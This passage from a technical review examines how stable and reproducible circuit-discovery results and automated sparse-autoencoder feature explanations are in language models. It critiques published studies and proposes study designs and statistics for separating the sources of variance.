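In an interchange intervention, the researcher takes an internal state from one prompt, inserts it into the run on another, and checks whether the model gives the first prompt's answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the model gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time at the best layer. The rate for pairs from different bands was within 0.004 of the rate for pairs from the same band.

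This result is less informative about mechanisms than it appears. The best layer was the last one in two of these models and more than four fifths of the way through the other two. By then, the residual stream may largely contain the answer. Swapping the residual stream shows that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but not that it found the answer by the same steps. At the first three layers, the swap never transferred the answer.

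The transfer tests can also miss differences in mechanism, because two circuits can have the same edges and work differently. ACDC makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so a circuit that transfers keeps each of its edges at every position, even if rare and common words need the edge at different positions. The circuit also keeps whatever information each edge carries. Franco and colleagues found that models performing IOI in several languages reuse the same components but often send language-specific signals between them.

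### Accuracy borrowed from unselected edges

How a researcher runs the circuit can make these comparisons meaningless. An edge-level test keeps clean values only on the selected edges, while a source-level test keeps them on all outgoing edges of any component that has a selected edge. A head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4B has 392 outgoing edges, so selecting one of them in a source-level test also keeps the other 391.

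For the strict core, the source-level test gave accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99, while the edge-level test gave 0.12 to 0.62. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that the strict core of Pythia-1.4B is almost a complete circuit. The source-level test also makes circuits harder to compare, because two circuits with quite different edges may become nearly identical once all the outgoing edges are restored.

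### Changing the words or changing the template

The frequency results may not contradict the finding that different templates engage different circuits, because the studies changed different things and compared the circuits in different ways.

| Study | Difference between prompts | Structural comparison | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Template | Overlap and edge rankings for single prompts | Exchange of two circuits in one example |
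| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | Overlap between variants | Each circuit on the other variant, 136 pairs |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Overlap between bands and between repeated draws | Each circuit on every band |

Wu and colleagues have the stronger structural evidence, because their two groups of SVA templates differ from each other far more than prompts within a group do. Their functional evidence is more limited, since it comes mainly from one exchange.

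Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated their core analyses on SVA with a single sentence structure, varying how common the nouns were. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from different draws. The own-band advantage was at most 0.019 and statistically significant in only one model. This doesn't contradict the template results, because a model could use the same circuit for common and rare nouns but a different one for another sentence structure.

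The experiment by Rai and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. For sequence completion, which is also a copying task, all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions, in line with the frequency study. For IOI, only three of 21 pairs did, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of task. The results also show that overlap is a weak indicator of function. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred in neither.

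However, Rai and colleagues bootstrapped the test prompts but kept each circuit fixed, so their noise floor leaves out the variation between circuits found on different samples. A failed transfer is evidence of a second mechanism only if circuits found on new samples of the same variant don't fail in the same way.

To decide between the two views, one could take templates from both of Wu and colleagues' SVA groups, find several circuits for each template using a new draw of prompts each time, and run every circuit on every template with an edge-level test. If the losses between groups are no larger than the losses between draws for the same template, the structural differences have little functional importance. If they are much larger, one could then disable the edges found in only one group and see whether the model fails on that group's templates but not on the other's. If this holds for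 both groups, it would be good evidence of two mechanisms.

### Several circuits can meet the same criteria

A larger sample can't single out one circuit if several satisfy the criteria equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Two numbers aren't identifiable from their sum, for example, however precisely you measure it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer on all inputs. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per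 circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could implement them. Across both algorithms, they found 159 different placements that passed interchange interventions perfectly. So even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. These counts need some caution because the search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by connections that have no effect. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they acknowledge that small networks may be a poor guide to language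 models.

Whether a result is identifiable depends on the criterion. An edge's mean exact score is well defined, and enough prompts will determine it. The invented edge has a mean of 1.0 no matter which circuits contain it. Keeping the 100 edges with the highest exact means also gives a unique set unless there are ties. But many circuits may fit the description "a small circuit that reproduces the model's answers".

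We would expect instability if several circuits qualify and the sample determines which one the algorithm finds. But instability can also occur when only one circuit is correct, because edges near the cut-off can fall on either side of it by chance. Stability doesn't prove that only one circuit qualifies, either. If two circuits are equally good and the algorithm always tests edges in the same order, it may return the same one every time.

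Bayat Makou and colleagues consider their results direct evidence for both sampling instability and several equally good circuits. They leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways. Their ablations are evidence against completely separate pathways, since removing any one of the 75 circuits left accuracy at 0.44% or less. A second pathway that shared no edges with the removed circuit should have kept working, unless the corrupted values interfered with it.

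### Testing one fixed circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, don't ask whether another sample would give the same circuit. They take a published circuit as given and test whether it has the properties that researchers claim for it. Three of their tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit may win on 40% to 60%.
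- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. The test corrects for the number of edges.

Two circuits known from the model's construction behaved as expected. The induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, while a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small passed none of the three tests. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

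Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed the strict tests but were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reject the hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real failure. The tests can miss failures often when there are few prompts. A circuit that beats the model on only 25% of prompts would pass the equivalence test about 77% of the time with 20 prompts, but almost never with 1,000. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit with large errors in both directions can pass while one that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails.

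More than one circuit can pass these tests, so they don't solve the identifiability problem. Testing a circuit on the prompts used to find it also tends to make the results too favourable.

### Stability as a property of the model

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats differences between circuits as information about the model. If a model has learned a general method for a task, it should use similar components for every version of that task. Sun avoids the selection rule by comparing full lists of average edge scores, called soft circuits, and measures the similarity of two soft circuits by the rank correlation of their scores. A model is stable on a task if the average similarity between the subtasks' soft circuits stays above a chosen level for each of the ways of dividing the task being considered.

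Sun divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a similarity of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also changed with the order of the numbers, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a should show neither difference. Sun also reports that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more stable.

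This interpretation needs a noise floor too. Sun computed only one soft circuit for each subtask, so the similarity between two samples of the same subtask is unknown. If it were only 0.6, two subtasks with identical true scores would also have a similarity of about 0.6. This risk is considerable because the rank correlation weights all of the model's more than 79,000 edges equally, and the order of the many edges with almost no effect is largely noise. However, the families follow the structure of the problems, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

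Low overlap between selected circuits is a poor substitute for Sun's measure. Among the Pythia models, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had the least similar circuits, yet it copied words almost perfectly in every frequency band.

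## What does a decomposition into shares find for explanations of model features?

Méloux and colleagues left dividing the variance into sources for circuits to future work. Van der Ben and colleagues attempted this division for feature explanations and report a percentage for each of five sources. Readers can use their published averages to check what those percentages measure.

### How a feature gets an explanation and a score

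A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain. Researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope that each feature will respond to a single thing. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders of the form

x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + e) + d.

The encoder E and the constants e turn an activation vector x into one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D then adds up one direction for each remaining feature, plus the constants d. The result, x̂, is a reconstruction of x. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂.

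Other architectures limit the number of active features differently. ReLU autoencoders penalize activity, and BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of each token. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested sets of features, so that a small set alone gives a rough reconstruction.

To explain a feature, researchers collect texts that strongly activate it, and the explainer model writes a short description such as "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions". The scorer model then uses the description to make judgements about texts. Van der Ben and colleagues used four scores.

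| Score | What the scorer does | Calculation | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is | Correlation between predicted and actual activation | 0 |
| Detection | Decides whether a text activates the feature | Average of the accuracy on active and on inactive texts | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Sees a text with some words marked and decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature | Average of the accuracy on correctly and on wrongly marked texts | 0.5 |
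| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept | Average precision when the feature's activation ranks the texts | About the share of texts that express the concept |

For example, a scorer that accepts 6 of 10 active texts and rejects 8 of 10 inactive ones gives a detection score of 0.7. For purity, suppose the three texts that express the concept rank 1st, 2nd and 5th by activation. The share of texts that express the concept, counting from the top down to each of these ranks, is 1, 1 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.87.

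The scores reward different qualities. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a scorer that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation, so simulation favours broad descriptions. A low score can also have several causes. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that it is hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the explaining and scoring worked.

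### The published shares

Van der Ben and colleagues took random features from autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. In each experiment they varied one factor and scored up to 267 features:

- Corpus: the Pile (the autoencoders' training text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- Draw: five random selections of 10 texts from the 100 on which the feature was most active.
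- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- Paraphrase: the original description or one of three rewordings.
- Architecture: BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The paper then estimated variance components with REML. The table gives the percentage shares from the paper's appendix, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
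|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 (29–48) | 50 (46–54) | 5 (4–7) | 4 (2–6) | 2 (1–5) |
| Pythia, detection | 60 (47–72) | 20 (16–24) | 11 (6–18) | 8 (5–12) | 1 (0–3) |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 (32–68) | 11 (10–13) | 11 (8–15) | 29 (15–46) | 0 (0–2) |
| Pythia, purity | 24 (20–28) | 63 (57–68) | 7 (5–9) | 7 (5–10) | 0 (0–1) |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 (31–48) | 47 (43–52) | 5 (4–7) | 5 (3–8) | 3 (1–5) |
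| Apertus, detection | 46 (37–57) | 17 (15–19) | 9 (7–10) | 13 (8–20) | 15 (9–23) |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 (17–44) | 8 (8–9) | 6 (5–7) | 57 (38–80) | 0 (0–1) |
| Apertus, purity | 23 (20–26) | 62 (56–68) | 9 (7–11) | 5 (4–7) | 1 (1–3) |

The draw accounts for the largest share of the variance in simulation and purity scores, and the corpus accounts for the largest share in detection scores. Architecture accounts for at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the scoring procedure causes more variation than the architecture. If one paper reports a higher score for its autoencoder than another paper reports for a rival design, the difference may therefore come from the corpus or the choice of examples.

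### Why can averages be stable when rankings are not?

The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance due to stable differences between features, varied greatly depending on the score and on which factor changed. When only the description's wording changed, it was 0.86 for simulation, 0.82 for detection, 0.65 for purity and 0.24 for fuzzing (apparently on Apertus). When the draw changed, it was negative for simulation and purity. A score that is reproducible when the description is reworded can therefore be useless when the draw changes.

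Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. For simulation, the overlap was 0.82 times the chance value on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus. On average, two top-ten lists shared fewer than one feature, so a researcher studying the ten best-explained features would get an almost entirely different set from each draw.

A stable average detection score is no evidence that the scores of individual features are stable. Over the five draws on Pythia, the average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629, although the overlap of the top-ten lists was only about twice the chance value. Even if each feature received a new random score in every draw, with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.055, the average over 240 features would have a standard error of only 0.004, because the random changes cancel out.

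Similar descriptions of a feature can get very different simulation scores. One Pythia feature received nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, each about algebraic equations. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Ties may cause some of the instability in rankings. The detection and fuzzing scores in the paper's examples vary in steps of 0.05, so many features probably have the same score near the cut-off. Which of them enter the top ten then depends on how the software sorts ties.

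### What are the percentages shares of?

The published formula includes stable differences between features in the total variance. The table has no column for features, yet each row adds up to about 100%. A draw share of 50% is therefore half of the variation from the five listed sources, not half of all variation in simulation scores. If stable differences between features made up half of the total variance, that draw share would be 25% of the total. The table also has a column for paraphrases, which the formula doesn't include.

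According to the formula, the corpus component measures how much changing the corpus raises or lowers all features' scores together. The paper's average scores show how large these common shifts were. For simulation on Pythia, the averages for the four corpora were 0.705, 0.674, 0.663 and 0.567, with a variance of 0.0035. The averages for the five draws have a variance of 0.057, and those for the three architectures have a variance of 0.0059. If the published shares measured common shifts, the draw's share would be about 85% instead of 50%, architecture's 9% instead of 2%, and the corpus's 5% instead of 38%.

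Most of the corpus share must therefore come from changes that differ between features, for which the formula has no term. For example, a switch to computer code may raise one feature's score and lower another's. The architecture share includes only differences between averages, because each autoencoder has its own features and no feature has a score under two architectures. The comparison between pipeline and architecture is uneven because the pipeline share also includes changes in single features. Judged by averages alone, architecture mattered more than the corpus for simulation on Pythia.

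The intervals are also too narrow for general conclusions. The explainer's share of 5% has an interval of 4–7%, although there were only two explainers. The interval probably reflects variation between features, and it doesn't measure how much the share would change with a third explainer.

### Five draws with the same pattern in two models

Random draws should hardly affect the average over all features, because favourable texts for some features would offset unfavourable texts for others. With about 200 features, the average simulation score should vary by around 0.02 between draws. The actual averages varied far more, and in almost the same way in both models.

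| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The two models have entirely different features, so chance can't explain the match. Something in the procedure must have changed from draw to draw in the same way for every feature. A shared random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) could have selected texts of the same ranks, in the same order, for all features. If the scorer also tends to predict higher activations for texts near the start of a list, a particular order would raise or lower all simulation scores together. This would also explain the negative average for draw 4, since an uninformative description should give a correlation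 of about zero. Using a separate seed for each feature would test these conjectures.

On Pythia, the common shifts account for nearly half of the variation in a feature's simulation score between draws. They also help explain the negative intraclass correlation, because the one-way version that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws counts common shifts as error. But removing the shifts would not make the scores reliable. Given shifts of this size, a negative correlation implies that stable differences between features account for at most about 16% of the variance within a draw. The near-chance overlap of the top-ten lists is further evidence of unreliability that the shifts can't explain, since a shift that affects all features equally doesn't change their order.

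Small test sets probably cause much of the remaining noise. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a correlation across tokens, but under the prompt they printed, the scorer gives only one number per text. If a score is based on 10 to 20 texts, predictions unrelated to the feature would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.33. The actual standard deviations between features on Pythia were similar, at 0.21 to 0.35. Scoring each description on several hundred texts would show whether the scores are still unstable.

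The draw also combines two sources of variance, the texts the explainer sees and the texts the scorer judges. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the variance comes from the scorer's texts, because the descriptions hardly changed between draws. To separate the two, one could test the descriptions from all five draws on one fixed set of texts, and test a single description on five sets.

### Is a corpus effect an error?

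A feature may respond to something that is common in one corpus and rare in another. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, only 190 were active on all four corpora. One of these was described as responding to diseases and bacteria on the three corpora of ordinary text, but to computer viruses on code. Its simulation score was between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four. Each description may be right about part of what the feature does.

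In such cases, changing the corpus changes the estimand, the average score over a stated population of texts. A description based on Wikipedia may explain the feature well for encyclopedic text and badly for code. Averaging over corpora would hide this difference, and counting it as measurement error would be wrong.

Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that specialisation explains the instability, because the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than expected by chance even between the Pile and C4, two general-text corpora. They report this overlap as 0.68 times the chance value for both models, but in their table 0.68 is Pythia's average over all pairs of corpora, and the average for Apertus is 0.97.

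Overlap between corpora also has to be compared with overlap between draws from the same corpus. For simulation, new draws from a single corpus gave overlaps of 0.82 and 0.97 times chance, so the rankings were close to random even when the corpus stayed the same. An equally low overlap between corpora is therefore no evidence that the corpora differ. For detection, the overlap was higher between corpora (4.3 and 9.2 times chance) than between draws (2.1 and 1.0), though the comparison isn't exact because the two experiments selected texts differently. Taking several independent samples from each corpus would separate the sampling noise in the corpus share from real differences between kinds of text.

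### How strong is the evidence about architecture?

Van der Ben and colleagues describe the differences between architectures as small and inconsistent. For simulation, the ranking did change between models. The Matryoshka autoencoder had the lowest average on Pythia (0.60, against 0.76 for ReLU) and the highest on Apertus (0.68, against 0.51 for BatchTopK). But each gap is nearly half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect rather than a small one.

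The gap on Apertus may be unrelated to architecture. The BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.51 in the architecture experiment but 0.67 in the explainer experiment, with the same corpus and explainer. The higher figure is almost equal to the Matryoshka average. The experiments drew their features separately, and many features had fewer than ten active texts, so the difference could come from which features qualified. Detection scores show the same discrepancy (0.70 against 0.62), which makes the 15% architecture share for detection doubtful.

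The autoencoders for Apertus also differed in more than architecture. The published sparsity figures imply about 4,100 active features per token for the ReLU version and about 160 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka version had fewer features in total and trained for more than twice as many steps as BatchTopK. The experiments are good evidence that scores depend on the pipeline, but they can't show that architecture matters little.

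### The stability check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before comparing scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor. They recommend changing the draw, because it is the easiest factor to vary and often the least stable. The scores pass if the average intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the overlap of the top-k lists is at least twice the chance value. Passing is a minimum condition and doesn't show that the scores measure interpretability.

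The overlap threshold is easy to meet. Two top-ten lists that share just one feature have an overlap 2.5 times the chance value in a pool of 239 features, and over 170 times the chance value in a pool of 16,384. Reporting the number of shared features alongside this ratio would prevent misunderstandings.

A failed check doesn't have to end the comparison, because a researcher can average several draws. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over K draws is

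Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the intraclass correlation for one draw. With ρ = 0.5, four draws are enough for a reliability of 0.8. With ρ = 0.1, it takes 36.

The checklist asks papers to report five things:

- the corpus, with its size and subject matter
- how many active texts the explainer saw, and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
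- at least one measure of stability

It omits the scorer, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one and that another might give different scores. The number of texts per score and the rule for including features would also be useful to add, since both may have affected their results.

### Would another training run find the same features?

All of these experiments take the list of features as given, but the list depends on the autoencoder's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed for the initial weights.

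Features have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, which makes the threshold less arbitrary.

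Two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was lower for autoencoders with more features and higher after longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap between seeds.

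A good explanation doesn't show that a feature will recur. Shared features had higher scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available partner under another seed had a cosine of only 0.10 and a score of 0.56. (The researchers picked this example for its contrast.)

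In an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can end. Later work suggests that the differences may be less serious than the percentages imply. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise a finding that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Two autoencoders might then describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. They would contain the same information, but an explanation of one axis would not carry over to the other autoencoder.

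The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features was 2% after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the smaller runs reconstructed the activations almost as well. We need to know how well two runs on 500 million tokens match each other to tell how much of the remaining mismatch comes from having less data. Automated interpretation scores showed no consistent trend with the amount of data, but training on activations chosen to be far apart gave higher scores than training on a random sample in 79% of comparisons.

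A shared seed can also make features look more stable than they are. According to Paulo and Belrose, every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another group found well-matched features in neighbouring layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should prioritise agreement between training runs.

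The decomposition by van der Ben and colleagues has no share for the seed because they used only one trained autoencoder for each combination of model and architecture. Any effect of the seed is therefore part of the apparent effect of architecture. Training several autoencoders of each kind with different seeds would separate the two effects for average scores. For individual features, this would work only for those that recur across runs, because a feature has no score in a run where it doesn't appear.

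## How should a study be designed to tell the sources apart?

Van der Ben and colleagues varied their factors mostly one at a time, so they couldn't measure how the factors act in combination. A circuit study can do better, because researchers can generate prompts cheaply and score all edges with a few passes per prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a complete procedure might look like this:

1. State the estimand: the population of prompts, the perturbation and the output measure. Fix the selection rule as well.
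2. Write 60 templates and set 20 of them aside for testing. With 10 prompts from each, this gives 400 prompts for finding circuits and 200 for testing them.
3. Score all edges on the same 400 prompts with every combination of estimator and perturbation, for example EAP and EAP-IG, each with corrupted prompts and with mean ablation. Store every edge's score on every prompt.
4. Patch a sample of 200 edges exactly on 100 of these prompts, under both perturbations.
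5. Repeat the whole pipeline, including selection and pruning, on resampled data. Use new datasets with new templates if possible, and otherwise draw whole templates with replacement.
6. Run the resulting circuits on the 200 test prompts, with the same perturbation for all of them.

The exact audit has to cover both perturbations because an approximation may work well for one and badly for the other. This takes 40,000 patched runs. The test prompts come from separate templates because testing new names in old templates would only show that the circuit works for sentences of a familiar form.

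It is best to make these decisions before seeing any circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) published a timestamped analysis plan before the main experiment and drafted one abstract for each possible outcome.

Even a held-out test can't distinguish between circuits that are equally faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A matches the model on every input, and so does a circuit with only B. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components matches the model under both interventions. In a language model,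 it is much harder to know which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

The table lists what each part of the design can measure.

| Source | Design | Statistic | What the statistic cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Many templates with several prompts each, exact scores | Variance between and within templates, clustered standard error | Whether other templates use a different circuit |
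| Approximation | Exact and approximate scores on the same pairs | Mean error, slope and residual variance for each edge | The error on a different population of prompts |
| Perturbation | Exact scores under each perturbation on the same prompts | Difference between the mean exact scores | Which perturbation suits the research question |
| Estimator and perturbation together | Every combination on the same prompts | Interaction contrast | How methods outside the study would behave |
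| Selection rule | Different rules and sizes applied to the same stored scores | The sizes at which each edge enters the circuit | Whether the scores are accurate |
| Sampling of the circuit | Whole pipeline on new or resampled datasets | Selection frequencies, number of exchanged edges | Whether the circuit is correct or the only one possible |
| Function | Each circuit on held-out templates | Faithfulness and circuit error | Whether two circuits work by the same steps |
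| Pipeline artifacts | Same pipeline on randomized models | Share of random models that score at least as well | Which mechanism the trained model uses |

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher has measured the invented edge's mean score with two estimators and two perturbations.

| | Corrupted prompt | Mean ablation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| EAP | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
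| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The four means have a variance of 0.065 around their average of 0.6. The estimator averages lie 0.2 above and below 0.6, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The perturbation averages lie 0.05 above and below it, which contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. If the two effects added up, exact patching with corrupted prompts would have a mean of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.85. Its actual mean is 1.0, and each of the other cells also differs from its prediction by 0.15. These differences are the interaction, which contributes the remaining 0.15² = 0.0225. The estimator therefore accounts for 62% of the variance, the perturbation for 4% and the interaction for 35% (rounded).

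A study that changes one factor at a time can't detect the interaction. Suppose exact patching with corrupted prompts gives a score of 1.0, switching to EAP lowers it by 0.7, and switching to mean ablation lowers it by 0.4. If the two effects simply added, EAP with mean ablation would score 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.1, but the actual score is 0.5. The predicted score has the wrong sign, so it would suggest that the edge works against the behaviour.

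The 4% share for the perturbation is also misleading, because mean ablation lowers the score by 0.4 with exact patching but raises it by 0.2 with EAP, and these effects largely cancel in the averages. The four means are easier to interpret without percentages. The edge has two true values, 1.0 and 0.6, because each perturbation defines a different estimand. EAP underestimates the first by 0.7 and the second by 0.1.

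Shares of variance depend on which methods are compared. If the researcher adds EAP-IG, with means of 0.9 for corrupted prompts and 0.6 for mean ablation, the shares become 57% for the estimator, 12% for the perturbation and 31% for the interaction. The perturbation's share triples, although the original four scores stay the same.

With real data, the means also contain sampling error. Since every prompt has all four scores, the researcher can compute the interaction contrast on each prompt,

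(exact, corrupted − exact, mean ablation) − (EAP, corrupted − EAP, mean ablation),

and average it over prompts. For the means above it is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. Anything about a prompt that raises all four scores equally cancels out. The contrast needs a clustered standard error, like any other average over prompts from shared templates.

### A grid of 15,840 analyses

Large factorial studies can become complicated. Mahale's experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small combines six scoring methods, seven kinds of ablation, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, four evaluation measures, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts.

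In a REML analysis of log circuit size, the interaction between ablation and corrupted prompt accounts for 78.8% of the variance, ablation alone for 4.4% and the evaluation measure for 0.7%. The published list of variance components has no separate term for the corrupted prompt, so the interaction probably includes the corrupted prompt's main effect.

The order of importance of the factors depends on which outcome is measured. Mahale also used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers where it mainly lies. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of analyses. This fell to 59% when both analyses used the same evaluation measure, a larger drop than for any other factor. The evaluation measure therefore mattered most for the statement, although it accounted for almost none of the variance in circuit size.

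Using the same sample of prompts made almost no difference to the 73%. Sampling could still have a noticeable effect on its own, because analyses that share a sample still differ in most other settings, and any of these can produce a different statement. To measure the effect of sampling, a study would have to compare analyses that differ only in the sample.

The grid also became unbalanced because the threshold rule found no acceptable circuit in 52% of the analyses, and these losses were uneven. Comprehensiveness, one of the evaluation measures, lost almost no analyses, so it makes up 52% of those remaining instead of the planned 25%. Any overall percentage from this grid therefore partly depends on which analyses remained. Mahale reports the losses for each evaluation measure, so readers can judge the problem.

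### Using a pilot to decide where to spend effort

A small pilot study can show which part of the design limits precision. Suppose a pilot gives the invented edge's variances of 0.16 between templates and 0.09 within them, and writing a template costs as much as scoring 100 prompts. For a fixed budget, the best number of prompts per template is

m = √((cost of a template / cost of a prompt) × (variance within / variance between)),

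which is √(100 × 0.09/0.16) = 7.5. The table compares three designs with a budget equivalent to 10,800 prompts.

| Prompts per template | Templates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.055 |

A pilot with ten templates can't estimate the variance between templates precisely. If the template means are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about half to more than three times the estimate. But m doesn't have to be exact. If the pilot estimate is twice the true variance, the formula gives 5 prompts per template, which raises the variance of the mean by only about 1%.

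The pilot's paired scores also help to divide the budget between exact and approximate scoring. Suppose the researcher combines n exact with N approximate scores, using the approximate ones as a control variate. The best ratio is

N/n = √((cost of exact / cost of approximate) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. Exact scores for 200 edges take about 200 passes per prompt, and EAP takes three. With a correlation of 0.83, the researcher should score about 12 prompts approximately for each one scored exactly. With a correlation of 0.42, the best number is about 4.

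Repeating the selection step on more bootstrap samples doesn't make up for a small dataset. A hundred samples give 4,950 pairs of circuits, all from the same original prompts. More samples make the estimate of the circuits' average overlap more precise but add no information about other prompts. If many edges in the pilot lie close to the cut-off, the researcher can either add more templates or report those edges as uncertain.

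### Is an overlap of 0.8 a good standard?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that circuit studies report the average Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test other settings and vary the perturbation. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, though they describe this threshold as tentative and say that a principled one needs wider discussion. A circuit that does not meet this minimum should come with a warning about its reliability.

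In their own bootstrap experiment, GPT-2 small on SVA is the only one of the eight combinations of model and task that passes, and its circuit has one edge.

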